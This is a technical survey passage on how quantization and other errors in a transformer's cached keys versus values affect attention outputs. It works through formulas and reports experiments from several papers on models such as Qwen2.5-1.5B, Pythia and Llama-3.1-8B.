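On Pythia-160M, the score-changing error did more damage than the random one at 96 and 92 percent of sites with two of the quantizers. With the third, a plain block quantizer, it did more damage at 73 percent of sites, and even the error that was supposed to have no effect did some damage. The test covers one generated token at a time, so it shows which errors affect the output immediately but not how the damage builds up over a long text.

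*HeadQ* also used the result to repair damaged keys. Future queries are unknown when the model stores a key, but each head's queries tend to lie in a few directions, which the method learns from sample queries. Correcting key errors along four learned directions per head cut the KL divergence to 19 percent of its original value, while the mean squared key error fell only to 94 percent. On Qwen2-0.5B, 2-bit keys with intact values raised perplexity by 41.5 percent, and the correction reduced this increase to 6.0 percent. On GPT-2, the increase fell from 15.6 to 1.7 percent. On Mistral 7B, where 2-bit keys had raised perplexity by only about 2 percent, the correction brought no gain. The method learned its directions from the same short passages on which it was tested, so these results may overstate its benefit, since queries can drift over a longer text.

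Reversing the sign of the correction made perplexity worse, which is some evidence that the correction works for the stated reason. With 3-bit keys on Pythia-160M, perplexity was 15.7 percent above normal without the correction, slightly below normal with it, and 51.9 percent above normal with its sign reversed.

### Does the softmax amplify key errors?

*D-Quant* attributes the fragility of keys to the exponential in the softmax, which amplifies their errors. This explanation is common, and D'Alberto (2026) argues for it at more length in *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant*. Suppose the score errors are random, with mean zero and variance σ². Because the exponential curves upwards, an error that raises a score increases exp(s_j) by more than an equal error in the other direction decreases it, so on average each exp(s_j) grows by a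 factor of exp(σ²/2).

D'Alberto notes that the factor cancels if the variance is the same for all keys, because it then multiplies every term of the softmax. Distortion remains when some keys have noisier scores than others, especially if those keys get the most attention. The effect also depends heavily on the size of the errors. The factor is 1.005 at σ = 0.1, which hardly matters, and about 3.1 at σ = 1.5.

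In absolute terms the softmax shrinks errors. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the change in the weights is never longer than half the change in the scores:

‖p̂ − p‖ ≤ ½ ‖ε‖

The result holds for ordinary length and the other standard measures of a vector's size, and one half is the smallest constant that works. A head comes closest to the limit when two tokens share nearly all its attention equally. Nair also perturbed attention scores that GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B computed on 100 prompts from each of two datasets. On one of the datasets, the largest ratios of weight change to score change were 0.4999 and 0.4995. In the worked example, a score error of length 1.5 produced a weight change of length 0.49, a ratio of about 0.33.

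The claim about amplification holds up better for relative errors. In the example, an error equal to 38 percent of the first token's score reduced that token's weight by 49 percent. According to He and colleagues, there is no amplification while the centred errors ε_j − ε̄ are well below 1, because each weight changes by a fraction roughly equal to its centred error. As these errors approach and exceed 1, the exponential outgrows its linear approximation.

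He and colleagues measured how often this happens when 4-bit rounding damages the queries and keys of two video models. Keys with centred errors above 1 held at most 7.1 percent of the attention weight. The first-order formula missed 6 to 29 percent of the output error in a typical head, but 68 to 98 percent when they pooled the errors of all heads. Most heads thus stayed close to the linear range, and a minority that left it produced most of the total error. These models attend over tens of thousands of video tokens, so the proportions may differ in language models.

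The harm from damaged keys also has an upper limit. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026) bounds the resulting output error by 2·V_max·TV, where V_max is the length of the longest value and TV, the total variation, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the attention weights. Because TV cannot exceed 1, even a very large key error can only make the head put its weight on the wrong tokens, which changes the output by at most 2·V_max. The output error from a damaged value has no upper limit, because it grows with the error in the value.

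When both keys and values are damaged, *Read What Matters* (2026) writes the output error as Σ_j (p̂_j − p_j) v_j plus the value errors weighted by p̂_j. It bounds the weight changes in the first sum using the softmax's factor of at most one half. Any enlargement of the error in absolute terms must therefore come from the query, which contributes a factor of up to ‖q‖/√d (2 in the example), and from the differences between the values.

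Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) measured these gains in Qwen2.5-1.5B in *Close Enough is Nowhere Near*. They moved keys by small amounts in 40 contexts and recorded how much of the displacement reached each stage. Some displacements were arbitrary, and others kept the keys close to ones the model could have produced. At the scores, the average gain was 0.51 for arbitrary displacements and 0.34 for realistic ones, so the error shrank. At the softmax output, the gains were 2.19 and 1.48, so the error grew.

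Deng and colleagues tested whether a model reacts catastrophically to keys that it would never produce. They concluded that it does not, because arbitrary displacements had only about 1.5 times the gain of realistic ones at both stages, and no layer showed a sudden jump. This is good evidence against a special sensitivity to unnatural keys, but it does not rule out that the model moderately enlarges errors in keys, since both gains at the softmax output are above 1. The gain increases about fourfold between the two stages. By Nair's bound, the softmax alone cannot cause this increase if the gains at both stages use the same units of length. The gain at the second stage presumably also includes the effect of the values, or of the several heads that read each key.

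### One key, several queries

Qwen2.5-1.5B uses grouped-query attention with 12 query heads and two key heads in each layer, so an error in one stored key affects the scores of six query heads. If the error changes each of those heads' outputs by a vector of length g, the six changes together have length √6·g, or about 2.4g, because each head writes to its own coordinates before W_O combines them. Deng and colleagues give the constant that governs the gain as √(2G) for a group of G query heads, which is about 3.46 here. Their formula's predictions correlated with the measured gains across layers at 0.999. They consider the factor real but far too small to explain the failures they observed.

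Grouping removes some of the protection that keys have, because an error that is null for one head can still affect another head that shares the key. In the worked example, moving the first key by 0.75 in its second coordinate did not change the first token's score for the query (4, 0, 0, 0). If another head in the group has the query (0, 4, 0, 0), the same error raises the token's score for that head from 0 to 1.5 and its weight from 0.107 to 0.348. Grouping alone cannot make keys more fragile than values, however, because the same six heads also read each stored value.

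An error that is not shared by all the keys is harmless to the whole group only if it is at right angles to all six queries. In a key with 128 coordinates, one query responds on average to less than 1 percent of a random error's squared length. Six queries that point in unrelated directions together respond to nearly 5 percent, and later tokens bring new queries that the error can also affect.

### Lost competitions

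Deng and colleagues attribute the harm from bad keys to competition. A token gets attention by outscoring other tokens, so the margin between them decides whether an error matters. The leading token in the example loses its place once its key moves by more than 0.5 against the query. In general, an error in that one key must have a length of at least

margin × √d / ‖q‖

to cause a route flip. This distance is simply how much further the leading key extends along the query than its rival does. If errors also push the rival's score upwards, each key needs to move only half as far.

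He and colleagues show a case from a video model in which score errors smaller than 1 reversed the order of the top two keys. Rounding gave the leading key a centred score error of about −0.75 and the next key one of about +0.75. The leading key lost roughly 60 percent of its weight, and the next key gained roughly 70 percent. With a correction for the rounding error, the two weights changed by only about 11 and 6 percent.

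D'Alberto goes further and argues that key errors, unlike value errors, do not average out over many tokens, because the softmax picks a winner. The first-order formula does not support this as a general rule. It is a weighted sum over tokens, so if attention is spread evenly over n tokens and their errors are small and independent, the errors partly cancel and the output error falls in proportion to 1/√n. The averaging fails when a few tokens hold most of the weight. D'Alberto himself predicts that extra noise will largely average out where attention is diffuse. His simulations with artificial vectors do support a link between the KL divergence and lost competitions. At four bits per number, three quantization methods damaged the weights to very different degrees, but for a given KL divergence they lost a similar share of the five tokens with the most weight.

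Deng and colleagues' main evidence comes from replacing parts of a model's cache. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B passages with questions about them and checked whether its short replies contained the answer. With its own cache, the model answered 66.5 percent of 200 items correctly. Accuracy fell to 3 percent when they added noise about 69 percent as large as the keys to the first layer's keys and left the other 27 layers unchanged. When they instead replaced each first-layer key with the most similar key from other passages, accuracy was 69.5 percent, even though these keys were on average no closer to the originals by cosine similarity than the noisy ones. Accuracy collapsed only when they replaced keys this way in most of the layers.

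The contrast confirms on a real task that the size of a key error does not determine how much harm it does. It fits the idea that noise disrupts margins that the model's own keys tend to preserve, but Deng and colleagues infer the lost competitions from accuracy rather than counting route flips. The questions also suit this explanation because each answer depends on finding one short span of text. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that tasks drawing on many tokens might suffer less.

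Competition also helps explain why an error in a key can do more harm than an error in a query. A query error δq changes the score of token j by δq·k_j/√d. If two tokens have similar keys, their scores shift by almost the same amount, and the shift nearly cancels. Rounding errors in the keys don't tend to cancel, because two similar keys can round in opposite directions. He and colleagues tested their correction on the three layers of a video model that low-precision rounding affected most. The output error was 18.7 percent with no correction, 18.4 percent with only the queries corrected, 4.0 percent with only the keys corrected, and 2.8 percent with both corrected.

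Tokens with similar keys tend to have a small margin between their attention scores, so a small error can most easily reverse which of them scores higher. This reversal hardly changes the output if the two tokens carry nearly the same value, but if their values differ, the head passes on the wrong content even though every stored value is correct.

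## How an error in a value changes the output

Suppose now that the keys are intact and only the values are wrong. The head still reads the right tokens in the right proportions, and the errors pass directly into the weighted sum. If δv_j is the error in the value of token j, the output changes by

δo = Σ_j p_j δv_j

Unlike the formula for key errors, this one is exact for errors of any size.

### A limit that doesn't depend on length

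The weights are positive and sum to one, so δo is an average of the value errors, and an average of vectors cannot be longer than the longest of them:

‖δo‖ ≤ Σ_j p_j ‖δv_j‖ ≤ max_j ‖δv_j‖

*Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* proves this bound and notes that it does not depend on the number of tokens. If no value is off by more than 0.1, the output is off by at most 0.1, whether the head reads ten tokens or 100,000. The output error reaches the limit only when the errors on all the tokens that receive weight have the same size and direction.

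Software can also measure a value's error when it rounds the value, before any later query exists. The system in that paper stores the largest value error in each block of 16 tokens. At each generation step, it multiplies each block's stored error by the block's total attention weight and adds up the results. The sum is an upper limit on the error that the rounded values cause in the head's output. Software can't compute a useful limit for keys until it has the query, because the effect of a key error depends on how the error lines up with the query.

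### When errors average out

Errors that point in different directions partly cancel. Squaring the length of δo separates the contribution of each token from the interactions between tokens:

‖δo‖² = Σ_j p_j² ‖δv_j‖² + Σ_{i≠j} p_i p_j (δv_i·δv_j)

If the errors are independent and average to zero, the second sum also averages to zero. If they also all have length e, the typical output error (its root mean square) is e·√(Σ_j p_j²). If the errors are all identical, the output error has the full length e, because the weights p_j sum to 1.

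| Attention | Independent errors of length e | Identical errors of length e |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over 100 tokens | 0.1e | e |
| All on one token | e | e |

In the first row each weight is 0.01, so the squared weights sum to 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, and the square root of that is 0.1. When all the attention is on one token, no averaging takes place and the factor is 1. The three-token example is close to that case, since its weights of 0.721, 0.265 and 0.013 give a factor of 0.77.

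Even a small correlation between the errors removes most of the benefit of averaging. If the errors on the 100 tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.1, the typical output error is 0.33e, more than three times what independent errors would give. Spreading the attention over 10,000 tokens would reduce it only to 0.32e, compared with 0.01e for independent errors.

Rounding can produce errors that are correlated across values. If some coordinate is slightly positive in every value and the quantizer rounds it to zero each time, every value receives an error in the same direction. A shift μ shared by all the values moves the output by μ. Keys don't have this problem, because the softmax cancels any shift that all keys share.

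### Weighting errors by squared attention

When the interactions between tokens are negligible, the squared output error is close to the sum of the squared value errors, each multiplied by p_j². *HeadQ* tested how well this sum ranks damage in the heads of Qwen2 by comparing four measures of value error by their Spearman correlation with the actual squared output error.

| Measure of value error | Correlation with output error |
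|---|---|
| Token errors weighted by p_j² | 0.984 |
| Error of the token with the most attention | 0.746 |
| Token errors weighted by p_j | 0.636 |
| Raw error, all tokens equal | 0.492 |

The p_j² measure has an advantage because it is one of the two terms in the quantity it predicts. The 0.984 result shows that the other term rarely changed the ranking, so the value errors in this test were at most weakly correlated across tokens. *HeadQ* tests one model here and acknowledges that correlated errors would make the measure too optimistic.

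Weighting each token's value error by p_j, the factor in the formula for δo, doesn't account for errors partly cancelling when they are averaged across tokens. If the errors are independent and of the same size, the squared output error is 100 times smaller when attention is spread evenly over 100 tokens than when it rests on one. The p_j-weighted total is the same in both cases because the weights always sum to one.

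*HeadQ* also repeated its equal-size test on values, using errors with the same mean square but different directions. Some added up in the weighted sum, some cancelled, and some were random. On GPT-2, the errors that added up changed the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of about 0.011, compared with about 0.0002 for the random ones. They did more damage than random errors at all 48 sites on GPT-2 and at 96 to 98 percent of sites on Qwen2. The corresponding figures for keys on GPT-2 were lower, but the test equalized error sizes only within keys and within values, so the comparison doesn't show which is more fragile.

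### Random noise and noise that resembles real values

The output error affects the model's predictions only after W_O maps it into the residual stream and later layers process it. Those layers may respond strongly to errors in some directions and hardly at all to errors in others. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Wang (2026) measured how much the direction of value noise matters to the model's predictions.

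Wang trained a transformer with 124 million parameters on web text, then ran it on new text while adding noise to the values shorter than the median in each head. These values received 56 percent of the attention weight. The length of each noise vector was a fraction ε of the head's median value length, but Wang chose its direction in several ways. "Structured" noise copied the direction of a real value from the same head at a random position, almost always in a different text. Gaussian noise pointed in an independent random direction for each token. A third kind used the same random direction for all the damaged values in a head. The table gives the increase in loss, in nats, from a baseline of about 3.37.

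| Direction of the noise | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | 0.035 | 0.479 | 4.163 |
| One random direction per head | 0.024 | 0.102 | 0.544 |
| Gaussian | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.140 |

At ε = 0.4, structured noise did 0.48 nats of damage and Gaussian noise of the same length did 0.032, a ratio of 15. Part of this gap arises because attention averages values across tokens, which cancels some of the Gaussian noise. Noise in a single random direction is no more meaningful to the model than Gaussian noise, but it cannot cancel across tokens, and it did about three times as much damage. Structured noise is also partly shared across tokens, because a head's values are spread unevenly through their space. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) notes that the coordinates of cached vectors are strongly correlated,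 so the vectors mostly lie in a lower-dimensional subspace.

Averaging explains only part of how value errors affect the output. Each time the length of the Gaussian noise doubled, the damage rose about fourfold, in proportion to the noise's squared length. The damage from structured noise rose fourteenfold between ε = 0.2 and 0.4, probably because W_O and the later layers are tuned to the directions that real values use, so they process a foreign value as information about the text, and the model uses it in its predictions once it is strong enough. Gaussian noise is spread across all 64 of the head's coordinates, so little of it falls in any direction that later layers use.

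The ratio of 15 should not be taken as typical, because it comes from one training run and falls to about 4 at ε = 0.2. Wang repeated the experiment on pretrained Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, adding noise to the shortest quarter of the values. Structured noise did only about one and a half to three times as much damage as Gaussian noise at these noise levels. It was worse in every model, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the model and the amount of noise.

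Wang ran these tests to study value gates, which multiply each value by a number between 0 and 1 computed from the value itself. A standard head has no such gate, so it passes on noise and content alike. A gate that suppresses short values halved the increase in loss from structured noise at ε = 0.4, to 0.238 nats, even though that model gave the damaged values slightly more attention. At ε = 0.8 the gated model did worse than the standard one, because the noise had made the damaged values long enough to pass the gate.

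Another model had no gate but could assign attention to an extra slot whose value is zero. Its weight on the damaged values was 34 percent instead of 56 percent, and structured noise at ε = 0.4 raised its loss by 0.056 nats. Weight and error multiply in the formula for δo, so cutting the weight by 40 percent should act much like cutting ε from 0.4 to 0.24. The increase is not far from the standard model's 0.035 nats at ε = 0.2.

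### Key errors and value errors compared

Laus and colleagues put both kinds of error into one formula. They prove that for small, independent errors with mean zero, the expected squared output error is a key part plus a value part, and that interactions between the two are of higher order. Leaving W_O aside, the parts are

key part: Σ_j p_j² ‖v_j − o‖² E[(q·δk_j)²] / d
value part: Σ_j p_j² E‖δv_j‖²

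where E stands for the average over possible errors. They call independence across tokens an idealization, because neighbouring tokens have correlated keys and values.

Both parts contain p_j², so averaging alone cannot explain why keys would be more fragile, and the difference must come from the remaining factors. The following is elementary algebra on the two formulas, not a published finding.

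Take a single token j and give its key and its value errors of equal length. If the key error lies along the query, the key does more damage than the value when

‖q‖ ‖v_j − o‖ / √d > 1

When the key and value errors have equal relative size, the left side gains a factor of ‖k_j‖/‖v_j‖, because the longer vector then has the larger error. If the errors also point in random directions, the left side is divided by √d, because only a small part of a random key error lies along the query, while a value error changes the output whatever its direction. The table gives the resulting ratios of key damage to value damage for the first two tokens of the worked example.

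| Errors compared | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length, key error along q | 0.77 | 2.06 |
| Equal relative size, key error along q | 1.72 | 3.71 |
| Equal length, random directions | 0.38 | 1.03 |
| Equal relative size, random directions | 0.86 | 1.86 |

Whether a key error or a value error changes the output more depends on which token receives it and on whether the error is measured in absolute terms or relative to the vector's length. The ratios hold for small errors, but larger errors in the first token follow the same pattern. Moving its key by 0.75 against the query caused a route flip and changed the output by 0.491. Moving its value by 0.75 in any direction changes the output by 0.721 × 0.75 = 0.541, slightly more. But 0.75 is 33.5 percent of the key's length and 75 percent of the value's. A value error of 33.5 percent changes the output by 0.242, about half as much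 as the key error.

For the second token, an error in the key does more damage than an error of the same length in the value. Moving its key 0.75 along the query, which raises its score, changes the output by 0.494, while an error of 0.75 in its value changes the output by 0.199. Changing the first token's weight has less effect because that token's value is already close to the output.

The algebra also indicates what would make keys more fragile in a real model. For random errors of equal relative size, the ratio is

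(‖q‖ ‖k_j‖ / d) × (‖v_j − o‖ / ‖v_j‖)

If the coordinates of queries and keys have a typical size of 1, as in the argument for dividing scores by √d, then ‖q‖ and ‖k_j‖ are both about √d and the left factor is about 1. The right factor is also near 1 when attention is spread over many unrelated values, because the values largely cancel, which makes o short. Keys and values would then be about equally fragile. If the coordinates have a typical size of 3, the left factor is 9. The model learns these sizes in training, and nothing in the softmax fixes them.

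The ratio appears to be well above 1 in at least one model. *Memory-Efficient Speculative Decoding with Quantized Draft KV Cache* (2026) added random noise of 3 percent relative size to the cache of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the model's top prediction stayed the same in 61.7 percent of cases with noisy keys and 99.2 percent with noisy values. When errors have a fixed absolute size instead, those in values can be more damaging than those in keys, as they were in Ouro.

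Comparing output errors by length may still understate the harm from key errors. A key error moves the output along v_j − o, towards or away from a value that the head read, so the error is made of real values in the wrong proportions. It therefore resembles Wang's structured noise more than his Gaussian noise, while random value errors are more like the Gaussian noise. If later layers respond to the two as they did in his experiments, a key error would do more harm than a random value error that moves the output equally far. This is an inference, because Wang damaged only values.

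For keys, Deng and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which random noise did more harm than real keys from other passages. But they chose the real keys most similar to the originals, which tends to preserve the ranking of the attention scores, while Wang took values at random from unrelated text.

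## Experiments that damage keys and values separately

Whether key errors or value errors do more harm in a trained model depends partly on how long its queries and keys are, so the formulas for these errors are not enough to determine which is worse. Several groups have therefore damaged the keys and values of a working model separately and compared the results.

### Noise in proportion to size

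The simplest of these tests is in *Memory-Efficient Speculative Decoding with Quantized Draft KV Cache*, by Saksham Gupta and Michael Li of Carnegie Mellon University. They took 128 blocks of 256 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on the first 255 tokens of each. They then added Gaussian noise to the cached keys, the cached values or both, in every layer at once, and compared the model's next-token prediction with its prediction from the undamaged cache. The standard deviation of the noise was a fraction α of the root-mean-square size (the square root of the average squared coordinate) of that layer's keys or values. The table gives the share of blocks in which the model's top prediction stayed the same.

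| Noise level α | Noise on keys | Noise on values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | at least 97.7% | at least 97.7% |
| 0.03 | 61.7% | 99.2% |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 95.3% |

At α = 0.01, neither kind of noise had much effect. At 0.03, noise in the keys changed the model's prediction in 49 of the 128 blocks, while noise in the values changed it in one. Noise in both changed it in 48 blocks, one fewer than noise in the keys alone, so the value noise added no visible harm. Value noise at 0.1 did less damage than key noise at 0.03.

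The gap between keys and values is wider when measured across all next-token probabilities than by the top prediction alone. At α = 0.03, the KL divergence from the undamaged prediction was 1.46 for keys and 0.0016 for values, a ratio of about 900. For small errors, this divergence grows with the square of the error in the model's final scores, so the ratio would mean that key noise changed those scores about 30 times as much as value noise did. This is a rough estimate at best, because key noise changed nearly two-fifths of the top predictions, which is too many for the error to count as small.

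Each block contributes only one prediction, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Its size is harder to interpret, because keys and values received the same amount of error only relative to their average size in each layer. If the keys in some layer are ten times as large as the values, 3 percent noise is also ten times as large in the keys. *Quantize What Counts* (2025) measured cached keys and values in models with up to 70 billion parameters and found a substantial difference between their norms.

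Scaling noise to an average over a whole layer can also mislead, because a few very large coordinates raise the average and the ordinary coordinates then receive noise far above 3 percent of their own size. Gupta and Li acknowledge that they did not measure such outliers in the keys. Scaling the noise to each vector's length, as *RippleKV* does for values, corrects for differences in size between tokens but not between coordinates.

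### Replacing coordinates with noise

Deng and colleagues damaged the same model in a different way. They took passages and questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and blanked out the answer in each passage. Qwen2.5-1.5B still answered 18.0 percent of 200 questions correctly from the cache of the blanked passage, because the rest of the passage sometimes reveals the answer. They then replaced a share of the key coordinates with equally strong noise and left everything else unchanged. They did the same with the values and used three random seeds throughout. They also recorded the cosine similarity between the damaged and the original cache, where 1 means the two point in the same direction.

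| Share of coordinates replaced | Accuracy, keys damaged | Cosine | Accuracy, values damaged | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.8% | 0.9949 | 19.8% | 0.9999 |
| 5% | 1.8% | 0.9606 | 17.5% | 0.9996 |
| 10% | 1.3% | 0.9576 | 8.2% | 0.9993 |
| 25% | 0.7% | 0.7986 | 2.8% | 0.9982 |

The model stores 256 key coordinates and 256 value coordinates per token in each layer, so 5 percent of either is about 13 coordinates. Losing 13 key coordinates removed nearly all the correct answers, but losing as many value coordinates had no measurable effect, so keys are far more fragile per coordinate.

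This probe can only detect harm. The cache does not contain the blanked answer, so damaging it cannot help the model find that answer, and 18.0 percent is both the starting point and the practical ceiling. The 19.8 percent in the table is chance variation. The missing answer also limits the comparison with values, because the model does not have to retrieve the answer from any value. The test measures only how much the damage disrupts guesses on about 36 of the 200 questions. Damaging values might do more harm in a task where the model has to copy a specific word from them.

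The cosine similarities complicate the result. Replacing a quarter of the value coordinates gave a similarity of 0.9982 and an accuracy of 2.8 percent. Replacing 1 percent of the key coordinates gave a lower similarity, 0.9949, but a much higher accuracy, 12.8 percent. Deng and colleagues cite this reversal as evidence that cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether a model can use a cache. By this measure, a smaller error also did more harm when it was in the values, though they do not draw that conclusion.

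The value cosines are also too high to have been computed on the values alone. Replacing a quarter of a vector's coordinates with noise of equal strength should lower the cosine to about 0.75. Most likely, the cosine covers keys and values together and the values are much shorter, though the paper neither states this nor rules it out. The drop in cosine would then equal the share of value coordinates replaced, multiplied by the values' share of the total squared length. All four value cosines fit if that second share is about 1 percent or slightly less, which would make the values about one-twelfth as long as the keys.

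If that assumption holds, the reported figures give the length of each error, both relative to the damaged vectors and on the same scale for keys and values.

| Damage | Error relative to the damaged vectors | Error relative to the whole cache | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of value coordinates | 32% | 2.8% | 17.5% |
| 1% of key coordinates | 10% | 10% | 12.8% |
| 25% of value coordinates | 71% | 6% | 2.8% |

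In relative terms keys are more fragile, because a 10 percent error in them did more harm than a 32 percent error in the values. In absolute terms values are more fragile, because the value error in the last row did more harm than the key error above it while being only about 0.6 times as long. Lu and colleagues found the same reversal in Ouro, where values accounted for most of the sensitivity to errors of a fixed size. The comparison at 5 percent of coordinates looks lopsided, but it would then compare a key error with a value error only a tenth as long.

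The results may also depend on which coordinates happened to be chosen. When the researchers replaced 1 percent of the coordinates in both keys and values, accuracy was 19.7 percent, higher than the 12.8 percent with keys alone, even though extra damage to the values cannot have repaired the keys. One percent of 256 coordinates is only two or three, and a draw that includes an unusually large coordinate would do much more damage than one that does not. Three seeds may be too few to average out this variation.

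At the same cosine, damaging a few coordinates badly had nearly the same effect as spreading the damage over all of them. At a cosine of 0.980, 0.3 percent of answers were correct when 5 percent of all coordinates were damaged, and 0.8 percent were correct when noise was spread over every coordinate. The model apparently cannot use the intact coordinates to compensate for a few badly damaged ones.

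### Random noise and real vectors

The damage in these tests consists of random numbers, which a model never encounters in ordinary use, so Deng and colleagues also compared random noise with real vectors from the same model. In one test, they added noise to the whole cache of the blanked passage. Accuracy stayed at 18.0 percent when the noisy cache had a cosine of 0.9999 to the original, but fell to 12.0 percent at 0.999 and 0.5 percent at 0.995. They then substituted the cache that the model computes from the full passage, which includes the answer. This cache had a cosine of 0.9949 to the original, about the same as the noisiest cache, but accuracy rose to 44.5 percent.

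The researchers describe this as an 89-fold gap at the same similarity. The ratio overstates the case, because only the real cache contains the answer. The test does show that a change of this size need not disrupt the model, whereas noise of the same size eliminated nearly all its correct guesses. Both changes affected keys and values together, so the test cannot separate their effects.

The layer experiment damaged only the keys. Adding noise to the first layer's keys ruined the model's answers on the full passages, but replacing them with similar real keys did not. The researchers also extended both kinds of damage to progressively more layers, up to all 28. The real keys came from a bank of 6,000 that the model had computed on other passages. Their average cosine to the true keys was 0.822, and the researchers set the noise to target the same value.

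| Layers damaged | Accuracy with noise | Accuracy with real keys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 69.5% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 74.5% |
| 8 | 3.0% | 61.5% |
| 12 | 3.5% | 53.0% |
| 16 | 2.5% | 30.0% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 28 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Noise in one layer did almost as much damage as noise in every layer. If each layer had contributed a small loss, accuracy would have declined gradually, as it did with real keys. Deng and colleagues conclude that noise can ruin a cache without building up over many layers.

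That conclusion applies to the first layer and may not extend to others, since every version of the sweep starts there. A smaller test on the blanked passages, with one random seed, suggests that later layers tolerate damage better. Destroying either of the first two layers reduced accuracy to zero, while accuracy was 15.5 percent after destroying layer 14 and 25.0 percent after destroying layer 27, compared with 18.0 percent for the undamaged cache. The noise in the sweep, at about 69 percent of the key's length, was more than twenty times the level at which Gupta and Li saw predictions change, although they damaged every layer. No matching sweep tested values, so it is unknown whether equally strong noise in the first layer's values would have done less harm.

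Substituting real keys is no longer harmless when it covers the whole model. Using the blanked passages again, the researchers moved every key in every layer part of the way towards its nearest match in the bank. Moving the keys a tenth of the way made no difference, but moving them a quarter of the way reduced accuracy from 18.0 to 11.0 percent, and moving them halfway reduced it to 0.5 percent. The researchers left every value as the model had computed it, so correct values were of little use once the keys had moved that far.

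### Editing the cache on purpose

Andrey Pustovit, an independent researcher, came across the difference between keys and values while trying to change a model's behaviour by editing its cache. In *Knowledge Packs*, he built one cache from careful code that checks for errors and another from careless code. He subtracted the second from the first and added the result, multiplied by a strength α, to the cache of a new task. He first did this to keys and values together, and coherence, which for these coding tasks means syntactic validity, fell to 27 percent at α = 1.0.

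He then edited only the values. The table gives coherence and a score from 0 to 9 for how many error-handling habits the code showed, over 15 tasks.

| Strength α | Qwen3-8B score | Llama-3.1-8B score | Qwen3-8B coherence | Llama-3.1-8B coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.47 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 1.13 | 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1.60 | 2.47 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.0 | 1.93 | 2.33 | 100% | 100% |
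| 3.0 | 0.40 | 1.93 | 20% | 100% |
| 7.0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 27% |

At α = 1.0, editing only the values did not harm coherence in either model, so the collapse in the first trial must be due to the key edits, either alone or combined with the value edits. Pustovit reports no trial that edited only the keys. The 27 percent figure represents four valid outputs from 15 tasks.

Coherence is also a weak test of whether editing values has damaged a model. In another test, Pustovit gave Qwen3-8B the passages needed to answer 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one passage, and edited the values in its middle layers to make the style more formal. Accuracy stayed between 72 and 73 percent up to an edit strength of α = 0.7, but fell to 40.5 percent at α = 2.0. Editing values can make a model much worse at answering questions about the text it was given,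 even at a strength that left its code syntactically valid.

### Why rotation interferes with arithmetic on keys

*Knowledge Packs* attributes the failure of the key edits to RoPE, which rotates each key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The same content therefore produces different cached keys at different positions. For example, if a pair of coordinates rotates by one radian per token, and the tokens at positions 0 and 3 both have the content (1, 0) there, their cached keys in those coordinates are (1, 0) and about (−0.99, 0.14).

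| | Position 0 | Position 3 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys, rotated | (1, 0) | (−0.99, 0.14) | (0.01, 0.14) | (1.99, −0.14) |
| Values, not rotated | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |

Adding the two values gives twice the content, and subtracting them gives zero, as it should. The two keys nearly cancel when added, and subtracting them leaves a large vector that reflects only the distance between the tokens. Coordinate pairs that rotate more slowly are affected less over short distances.

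The explanation holds only when the arithmetic mixes positions. Write R_m for the rotation at position m. Rotation is linear, so for two keys at the same position

R_m a − R_m b = R_m (a − b)

and adding this difference to a third key at position m is as clean as the same operation on values. If the careful code, the careless code and the new task lined up token by token, RoPE would do no harm. They probably did not line up, because code that checks for errors tends to be longer, but Pustovit did not test the explanation. He could have done so by undoing the rotation before the arithmetic and restoring it afterwards.

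Another of his experiments shows that wrong positions do not always reduce accuracy severely. He processed two passages separately, so that both caches started at position 0, and then joined the caches. Qwen3-8B answered 78.0 percent of 200 questions correctly from the joined cache, compared with 84.0 percent when it read both passages in a single pass. Processing the second passage with the first already in the cache, which corrects the positions, raised accuracy to 84.5 percent. However, the joined cache still had the correct distances between tokens within each passage, whereas adding together keys from different positions corrupts every key involved.

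### Rebuilding missing keys and values

Keys were also harder to replace than values in an experiment where rotation is unlikely to be the cause. *EchoKV* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves memory by discarding part of the cache and predicting it from what remains. To halve the cache, it groups the layers in pairs, keeps everything in the first layer of each pair, and trains a linear map to predict the second layer's keys and values from the first's. Every layer keeps the full keys and values for the first four tokens and the latest 128. The main version predicts keys before rotation and then applies RoPE.

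The researchers predicted only the keys of Llama-3.1-8B and kept its true values, then did the reverse. They tested both versions on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks. As they stored less of the cache, accuracy dropped substantially with predicted keys but held up well with predicted values.

Unlike the noise experiments, this comparison does not separate how large the errors are from how much harm an error of a given size does. A linear map may simply predict values more accurately than keys. Ji and colleagues lean towards this explanation and suggest that values are more similar from layer to layer than keys are. They also point out that keys are usually easier than values to compress with methods that keep only the cache's main directions.

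They followed this with a hybrid that compresses keys that way but still predicts values. The table shows average scores on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks that mostly require finding or tracking items in a long text.

| Model | Full cache | Cache kept | Keys and values predicted | Keys compressed, values predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.6 | 50% | 83.5 | 86.5 |
| | | 30% | 60.3 | 58.5 |
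| Mistral-7B | 82.7 | 50% | 69.1 | 79.9 |
| | | 30% | 35.1 | 61.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 93.7 | 50% | 90.5 | 91.4 |
| | | 30% | 77.1 | 16.8 |

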